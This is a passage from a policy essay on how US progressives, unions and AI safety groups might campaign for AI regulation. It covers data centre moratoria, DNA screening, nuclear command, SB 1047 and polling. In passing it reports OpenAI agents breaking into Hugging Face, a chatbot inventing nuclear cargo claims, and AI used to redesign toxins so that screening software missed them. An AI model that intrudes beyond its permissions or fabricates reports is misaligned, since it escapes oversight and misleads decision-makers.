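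This narrower halt would do little for the climate. Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35 percent of AI servers' power in 2024 and will use about 20 percent in 2030. Even if AI servers used all of the 649 TWh forecast for 2030, ending every training run would save only about 130 TWh. The remaining 519 TWh would still be 2.7 times what all American data centres used in 2024.

Bregman objects that moratoria don't work, because companies barred from California will build in Texas and, if barred there, in Abu Dhabi. He gives no evidence, but the claim is plausible for the local or partial bans that have spread so far. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). New York's statewide pause applies only to projects above 50 megawatts. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier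 in the year, but the governor vetoed it (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026).

If a local ban on data centres pushes construction to another state, whether it has failed depends on its purpose. The town has still protected its water and avoided the noise. But a model trained in Texas is as dangerous to New Yorkers as one trained in New York. The move could also increase emissions. A project using 1 TWh a year would emit 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide annually on a grid that emits 200 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 500,000 tonnes on one that emits 500 grams.

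A national moratorium makes it harder to move data centres elsewhere. S. 4214 would also address Bregman's point about Abu Dhabi by banning exports of AI chips for data centres to any country without comparable laws. The Montreal Protocol, which helped protect the ozone layer, used a similar method. Its members restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out costly.

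The Protocol, however, required countries to phase out a few chemicals for which industry was finding substitutes. A country that wanted American chips under S. 4214 would need rules on AI safety, jobs, shared wealth, electricity bills and union labour. Probably no country has all of these, so the ban would cut off America's allies as well as its rivals. The ban would work better if it required only safety rules.

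Bregman calls the American government "increasingly fascist", so his own case for building in democracies is mostly a case for building in Europe. But by his figures, Europe has less than 7 percent of the world's compute, compared with 74 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China. If Europe doubled its compute while everyone else's stayed the same, its share would rise to about 13 percent. That might make Europe less dependent, but it wouldn't give Europe control over the frontier.

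Electricity would also limit how fast Europe could build. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers won't build all of them, but faster permits wouldn't supply the power.

### Where the aims conflict

Clean power does not make a model safe. A model trained entirely on solar energy could still help a terrorist make a virus. If a government let companies build as soon as they met its environmental conditions, the richest would meet them first, and those companies also train the most powerful models.

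Even a promise of clean power can mislead. If a data centre buys the whole output of an existing nuclear plant, the households that relied on the plant may get their electricity from gas instead. Total emissions would then rise, although the company could still say its power is clean. To avoid this, a rule would have to require new clean power, built near enough and early enough to serve the data centre.

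Measures to protect households from higher electricity bills can harm the climate. If a state requires data centres to supply their own electricity, they will often install gas turbines. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, and calculates that a site needs generating capacity 30 to 70 percent above its demand to run reliably.

AI might help the climate enough to change this calculation. The IEA thinks well-documented uses, such as tuning factory equipment, could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome obstacles such as a lack of skilled staff. That is almost four times the electricity it expects data centres to use in 2030. But it estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, which might cancel the saving.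 The IEA expects energy policy and energy technology to matter far more than either effect.

These savings are a poor argument against pausing frontier AI, because factories can run their furnaces efficiently without superintelligence. A halt on the largest training runs would leave existing tools available, though a general moratorium could reduce the savings if it left too few computers for useful work.

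Better information about data centres' electricity use would serve nearly all of these aims. No federal agency tracks it. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked the government in March 2026 to require companies to report it, and Fortune describes a bipartisan bill that would have the government measure it. Utilities could use the figures to plan the grid, climate officials to estimate emissions, and AI inspectors to look for sites large enough to train a frontier model.

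They would also need to know what the computers were doing. S. 4214 would require quarterly reports on each data centre's water, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals and wages, but not on the models that companies train there. This omission is strange, though easy to correct, because Sanders presented the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", in his office's words.

### Pandemics and nuclear weapons

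Biology is where AI safety fits most naturally with older public health policy. The Common Dreams article describes scientists who used AI to design complete viral genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses that kill *E. coli*. These viruses infect only bacteria and might help to treat resistant infections. The experiment shows that AI can design a whole working virus, but not that it can design one capable of causing a human pandemic.

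The article would make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. A seller compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks the customer if it finds a match. The law should apply to every seller, because one company's refusal achieves little if the buyer can order from another that doesn't screen. Screening software also needs regular updates. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that they had used AI to redesign toxins so that the software missed many of them. It caught most of them after its makers improved it.

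The article also calls for oversight of automated laboratories, limits on access to the most dangerous AI capabilities, and enforceable international rules against AI-assisted biological weapons. A left programme could add better ventilation in schools and hospitals, stocks of protective masks, and routine testing of sewage for new diseases. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so voters could support them whatever they believe about AI.

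Nuclear policy has fewer links with AI, but one, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, is very important. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system might have acted on the report. In 2023 Senator Markey, who also wrote the *AI Accountability Agenda*, introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use them.

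Human control would be less reassuring if the human relied on a report written by an AI system, which could invent facts. One chatbot falsely reported nuclear parts aboard a Chinese ship. A programme could therefore also give leaders more time to check warnings by taking some missiles off high alert. It could require Congress to approve any first use of nuclear weapons, as Markey has long proposed. It should also seek a replacement for New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Negotiators working on AI could learn from those inspections, although computers are harder to count than warheads.

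### One bill or several?

A bill that covers more issues gives legislators more reasons to oppose it. Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, supports many of the left's aims but thinks reforms should treat AI's social and technological problems separately. He wants companies to pay for the energy they use, higher taxes on profits and stronger competition law, and points out that none of these is specific to AI. A legislator can vote to make large electricity users pay for new power lines without taking a position on superintelligence.

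Sanders's moratorium, by contrast, would let construction resume only after Congress had met eight conditions, covering product safety, job losses, shared wealth, electricity bills, the environment, local consent, subsidies and union jobs. If each had a 70 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance of all eight passing would be about 6 percent (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058). The conditions aren't independent, since a Congress that supported one would be more likely to support the rest, but each extra condition still makes a long moratorium more likely.

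Sanders might reply that this gives the left bargaining power. Once the moratorium was law, AI companies would need the eight conditions to pass before they could build, so they might lobby for measures they now oppose. But it would be easier for them to persuade a later Congress to repeal the moratorium with none of the conditions met.

More politicians support regulating data centres than stopping them. Of the congressional candidates who won in November 2026, 62 percent favoured regulating data centres or attaching conditions to them, and 16 percent favoured a ban or moratorium, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). In Washington State in December, Governor Bob Ferguson backed stricter regulation while environmental justice groups asked for a moratorium, according to Sundberg (2026), in *Ferguson Backs Data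 Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*. New York may end up with both, as lawmakers there say the state's moratorium doesn't go far enough and a bill to regulate data centres strictly is on its way to the governor, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

Climate policy shows that bundling sometimes works. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap carbon emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2022 Democrats combined clean energy subsidies with cheaper medicines and a minimum tax on large companies, and passed the package with the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. An earlier and much larger package had failed because one Democratic senator refused to support it. In 2025 Republicans used their own package to end many of the subsidies early.

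Democrats passed the 2022 package with a bare majority because the Senate has a special procedure for taxes and spending. AI licensing and a ban on superintelligence are mainly regulation, so they would normally need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, including some Republicans. Until January 2029 they would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A left government could put clean energy, pandemic preparation and taxes on AI companies into one budget, but it would do better to seek votes for AI licences, DNA screening and electricity reporting separately.

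## Would a left campaign strengthen AI safety or polarise it?

A federal law on frontier AI would need Republican votes in the Senate, and a left campaign for one could lose them. If Americans came to see AI safety as a progressive cause, Republicans who now support it might turn against it. But without a large campaign, AI companies may face no opponent strong enough to make Congress act.

### What voters want, and how much they care

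AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted one of the best recent polls that break down views on AI by party. It surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view and only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly.

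*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on this and on protecting workers. Democrats gave more weight to the environment, and Republicans to economic growth and competition with China.

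Other pollsters have found gaps of very different sizes between the parties. The table adds a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), a December 2025 poll described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, and a survey of 1,330 citizens that the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran in February and March 2026.

| What respondents said | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
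|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison | 85% | 84% |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Cobb County Courier | 60% | 53% |
| I worry that AI will cost me my job or some of my hours (employed people only) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 50% | 32% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% |

Survey respondents from different parties barely differ on whether AI is risky, but they differ much more on whether it is moving too fast and whether they fear for their own jobs. This would make it harder to unite the country around jobs, though Republicans do want the government to protect workers in general.

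Support for regulation is also broad. In the December poll, 58 percent wanted strict government rules, with no real gap between the parties. *The AI Safety Majority*, published by the AI Policy Institute, reports that only 16 percent of voters, and no more than 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI, though the institute campaigns for regulation.

A ban on superintelligence polls well too. In a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, 68 percent backed the pause and ban Sanders and Casar had just announced (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). But most people had only just heard of the idea, so their answers would have depended heavily on how the pollster described it.

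These polls measure how many people agree, not how much they care. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales, but the proposal got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Senators knew that opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to base their vote on the issue.

Suppose 68 percent of voters support a ban on superintelligence, but only one supporter in fifty would change their vote because of it. A candidate who opposes the ban then loses about 1.4 percent of the vote. If backing the ban would provoke industry advertising that loses the candidate 2 percent, opposing it is safer. If one supporter in twenty would change their vote, opposing the ban would lose the candidate 3.4 percent, and backing it would be safer. A campaign therefore needs to make existing supporters care more about the ban, and winning new ones matters less.

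There is little sign yet that many voters care much about losing control of AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*, but said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

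Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their side would handle it better. A left campaign therefore has room to win people over, but it could also damage the existing consensus.

### California's bargain

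AI safety groups and progressives first worked together on a major bill in California. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

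Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to AI safety, gave the supporters' account of the bill, based largely on anonymous sources. The bill had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety supplied technical knowledge, and Encode Justice was a youth movement founded by teenagers. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wants to spread the benefits of AI widely, contributed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who couldn't afford to train useful models. The blog says only that "some kind of deal" brought CalCompute and the safety measures together.

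Including CalCompute in the bill was a sensible deal. It didn't weaken any of the safety rules, and a cluster for university researchers would add little to the race between the largest companies. It also gave people who had never worried about extinction a reason to support the bill. The Hollywood actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, later backed the bill, mainly because its members feared that AI would copy their voices and take their work.

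OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic came round after Wiener accepted some of its changes. After opponents released a poll with heavily slanted wording, both sides agreed on a fairer question, and Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 percent, with strong support in both parties. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9.

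Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might hold back innovation. Astral Codex Ten argues that the first reason was a pretext, because nobody on either side was asking for stricter rules on small models. It suggests that Newsom was returning a favour to donors such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive the 2021 recall election. This is a guess about motive, but neither it nor Newsom's stated objections concerned CalCompute.

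So the alliance with progressives didn't defeat the bill. Neither did a split between left and right, because the governor who vetoed it and its most surprising opponent, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, were both Democrats.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who report dangers. It omits the audits and the shutdown requirement, and limits fines to $1 million per violation. It keeps CalCompute only as a plan, with a group set up to design the cluster and report by January 2027. Building it would need more money from the legislature. Encode and Economic Security's Californian branch continued their partnership after the veto by sponsoring this bill as well.

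After the 2024 veto of SB 1047, some of its supporters considered building a much bigger alliance. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host close to effective altruism, floated an "Omnibus AI Bill" that would also cover the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethics campaigners. The policy writer Dean Ball said this might work but warned that it would turn AI safety into "just another generic left-wing cause". He noted that some actors who had backed SB 1047 didn't believe in catastrophic risk.

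Astral Codex Ten had expected the left to reject such an alliance, but Jacobin and Current Affairs covered the bill fairly. It concluded that socialists had seen people who feared AI fight OpenAI, Google and Meta, and realised that they weren't simply advertising it. Many on the left still suspect that they are, but publicly fighting the companies does more to dispel that suspicion than writing essays.

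### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

The Future of Life Institute has tried to build an alliance across the political spectrum. In March 2026 it published a declaration signed by progressives, unions, faith groups and Steve Bannon. Its five themes, according to Dawn, include keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable. On 15 September several hundred people gathered in Washington for the institute's Pro-Human Assembly, which aimed to make Congress act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

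Sanders said regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". Casar also spoke, as did Liz Shuler, who leads America's main union federation, the AFL-CIO, and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers. So did a Catholic archbishop, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot.

Bannon followed Sanders and also attacked the "oligarchs", but the two disagreed about what to do. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bannon also thought Congress was too slow and that Trump should act alone.

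The Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site condemned the event in *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026). It called Bannon a fascist and accused Sanders and the union leaders of making the far right respectable just as opposition to Trump was growing. It also attacked the Future of Life Institute, which took $10 million from Musk in 2015 and offered $100,000 in 2022 to a foundation linked to a far-right Swedish newspaper. The institute has said it withdrew the offer after looking into the foundation, and paid nothing.

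Other reporting supports part of the complaint. Humans First, a campaign group involved in the assembly, was touring the country to oppose data centres. According to Spitfire News, one of its organisers, Joe Allen, had been a correspondent on Bannon's podcast, and Amy Kremer joined him at an event in Florida. Kremer's previous group organised the rally that came before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. But Humans First also employs Alex McCoy to build support on the left, and The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* attacks the group from the right as a front for left-wing effective altruists.

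Much of the American left said nothing. The World Socialist Web Site's *Silence of the lambs* (2026) complains that Jacobin published three articles on AI that week and none about the assembly, though one of them carried a photograph of Sanders speaking there.

The objection has some force, because a union member who sees Shuler and Bannon at the same event may trust Bannon more on immigration as well as on AI. But Sanders has worked with the right before without merging the two movements. He and the conservative senator Mike Lee disagreed about nearly everything, but together they led a resolution to end American support for the war in Yemen, which passed both houses of Congress in 2019 before Trump vetoed it. An alliance on AI would be safest if it were also limited to one measure, such as a bill to give independent testers access to frontier models. The assembly went further and launched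 a standing coalition of more than 50 organisations, which plans to campaign in state legislatures from January 2027.

It had little immediate effect on the people who control Congress. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had said that weekend that companies should police AI safety themselves and that a moratorium would let China win. But Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, which widened support for the idea among Democrats.

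### Would mass unemployment lead to a ban?

Two philosophers at the University of Oslo have a more radical idea. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, start from another group's argument that preventing small AI accidents could backfire, because people may not support a ban until they have seen AI do harm. That group suggested allowing some accidents and using the outrage. Sterri and Skjelbred object that this is hard to justify morally, and that a dangerous system might behave well until it was too strong to stop, in which case no warning would come. They propose using unemployment instead:

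1. AI replaces workers quickly, in many countries at about the same time.
2. Workers blame AI instead of themselves, and get angry.
3. Unions turn the anger into a political demand, with help from small businesses that also face ruin.
4. Labour movements press their governments to sign and enforce an international ban on frontier AI research.

The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, governments can make small concessions, and each worker may see the loss as a personal failure to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, for a time, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

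They admit that this is "ethically dubious" and could make the world more dangerous. Some unemployed scientists might help terrorists, and angry voters might choose authoritarians who refuse to cooperate with other countries. The plan would also need some people to speed up automation while others organised its victims, and it would collapse if the victims found out.

No left-wing party could adopt a strategy of opposing help for the unemployed, because providing that help is the left's main economic promise. A union that had opposed it would have no claim on unemployed workers' loyalty. A milder version of the strategy, in which unions respond to job losses that happen anyway, deserves a proper test.

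Unions' record suggests that they would bargain over how AI is introduced rather than seek a ban. In 1960 the union of West Coast dockworkers accepted machines that would eliminate much of its members' work, in return for job guarantees and money for early retirement. Hollywood's writers settled in 2023 for control over how studios used AI. At a meeting with Sanders in April 2026, the leaders of many of the biggest American unions called for an "equitable rollout" of AI, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Weingarten has held up an agreement with Microsoft on protecting students' data as a model.

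Those demands make sense for workers. A translator who has lost work to an existing model gains nothing from a ban on training a better one, but would benefit from retraining, a basic income or limits on how clients use the model. A research ban would mainly help people who still have jobs and expect to lose them to the next model. There may be many such people, since 41 percent of employed people in the Annenberg survey worried about losing work to AI, but people are less likely to act over a layoff they fear than over one that has happened.

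Sterri and Skjelbred also seem to have the timing wrong. They expect mass automation to come before the most dangerous models, because investors won't keep funding research unless companies can sell the results. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while economists were still arguing over whether AI had raised productivity. So far, accidents have done more than unemployment to put a ban on the agenda. Sanders and Casar announced theirs after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks rather than a wave of layoffs.

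Labour can still matter without mass unemployment. Transformer reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came to the Stop the AI Race campaign's protest outside Anthropic's office in March. Unions have millions of members, paid staff and long experience of getting people to vote. They could make more supporters care enough to switch their votes, provided safety groups give the unions something in return, as they did with CalCompute.

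### Alex Bores and the money

Alex Bores tested whether a candidate could win by promising to regulate frontier AI when he ran in the Democratic primary for an open seat in Manhattan. As a state legislator, he had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in a weakened form in December 2025.

The industry targeted Bores early. Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. Although the network opposed strict AI rules, one of its advertisements appealed to Democrats' anger about deportations by attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the immigration agency ICE.

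Safety advocates also had money, but less. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was a seventh of what Leading the Future claimed to have raised. Because the money came from a frontier AI company, a candidate who accepted such help would find it harder to claim independence from the industry.

Bores lost the primary in June. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, describes the race as "centered on AI safety", but we can't tell from one defeat whether voters rejected his position, believed the advertisements or liked a rival more. His opponents had little reason to defend the AI companies in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, so voters may not have seen much difference between the candidates on the issue. The result does suggest that being known for AI safety wasn't enough to win,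 even in a district where regulation was probably popular.

Leading the Future may also frighten other politicians who want to regulate AI. If a few well-publicised losses persuade the rest to keep quiet, it doesn't have to defeat them all. That makes unions and local campaigns more valuable, because they can promise a candidate volunteers and votes as well as money.

November's results were more encouraging, but mostly for the regulation of data centres, which most winning congressional candidates supported. Democrats won the midterms, though voters had many other reasons to punish Trump's party. Voters would notice within a year if a candidate kept a promise to protect them from higher electricity bills, but they may never know whether a safety law prevented a disaster.

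### Is AI becoming a party issue?

A left campaign could polarise AI safety along party lines, as happened with climate change. In 1997 roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans told the polling company Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two fifths of Republicans. Oil companies and conservative think tanks had spent years casting doubt on the science, and its best-known defender was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president. Bregman compares his own warnings about AI to Gore's, but Gore's example also suggests that a messenger tied to one party may put off supporters of the other.

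The 22-point gap on whether AI is moving too fast could be an early sign of the same split. If so, Sanders isn't the only possible cause. Less than two weeks before the AP-NORC poll, Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown. Republicans may have been following Trump, who would probably have opposed a slowdown whoever proposed it.

Verasight's poll on Sanders's public fund offers the best direct evidence of his own effect, and it is mildly reassuring because naming him made little difference. But respondents read his name only once, and years of advertisements linking AI safety to socialism might have a much larger effect.

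The current divisions are as much within the parties as between them. Newsom and Pelosi opposed SB 1047, while Wiener and the unions supported it. Trump and Johnson reject a slowdown that Bannon and some Republicans in Congress want. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) argues that the real divide is between populists, who distrust established institutions, and institutionalists, who want to work through them. On that view, a campaign against a few powerful companies could attract Republicans who would reject a campaign for bigger government.

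A left campaign might also neglect catastrophic risk. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that he feared a movement trying to satisfy everyone would drop existential risk, and that popular demands such as data centre moratoriums don't necessarily make good policy. McCoy replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will shape what it passes. If safety advocates stay out, he said, their community's "concerns will be left out".

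Anger can also lead to violence. In April somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The man police arrested had posted in an online forum run by the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer argues that a movement gives angry people a better option than violence. That is plausible, but a death in such an attack could still turn the public against every group that had called AI executives a threat to humanity.

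McCoy told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with larger groups. Some on the right also confront the companies. Bannon attacks them constantly, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley co-wrote a bill to test their models. One speaker at a conference of nationalist conservatives, quoted in *Excerpts on AI*, even urged the right to join forces with unions. But the right's critics of AI face a president who opposes them, and they have no organisation on the scale of the AFL-CIO.

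Suppose, in the earlier example, that a left campaign persuaded one supporter in twenty to vote on the issue, up from one in fifty, but drove away enough Republicans to cut total support for a ban from 68 to 55 percent. Opposing the ban would then lose a candidate about 2.8 percent of the vote, twice as much as before, so the campaign would have increased the overall pressure on politicians. But most of that pressure would fall on politicians in places where Democrats already win, and a bill would still need Republican votes to pass the Senate.

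A left alliance can tolerate some polarisation in California or New York, where Democrats hold large majorities and its main obstacle may be a Democratic governor, but not in Congress. Unions and progressives could still campaign loudly there for shared wealth and workers' rights, but a bill on testing or licensing frontier models would stand a better chance with a Republican lead sponsor and no mention of oligarchs.
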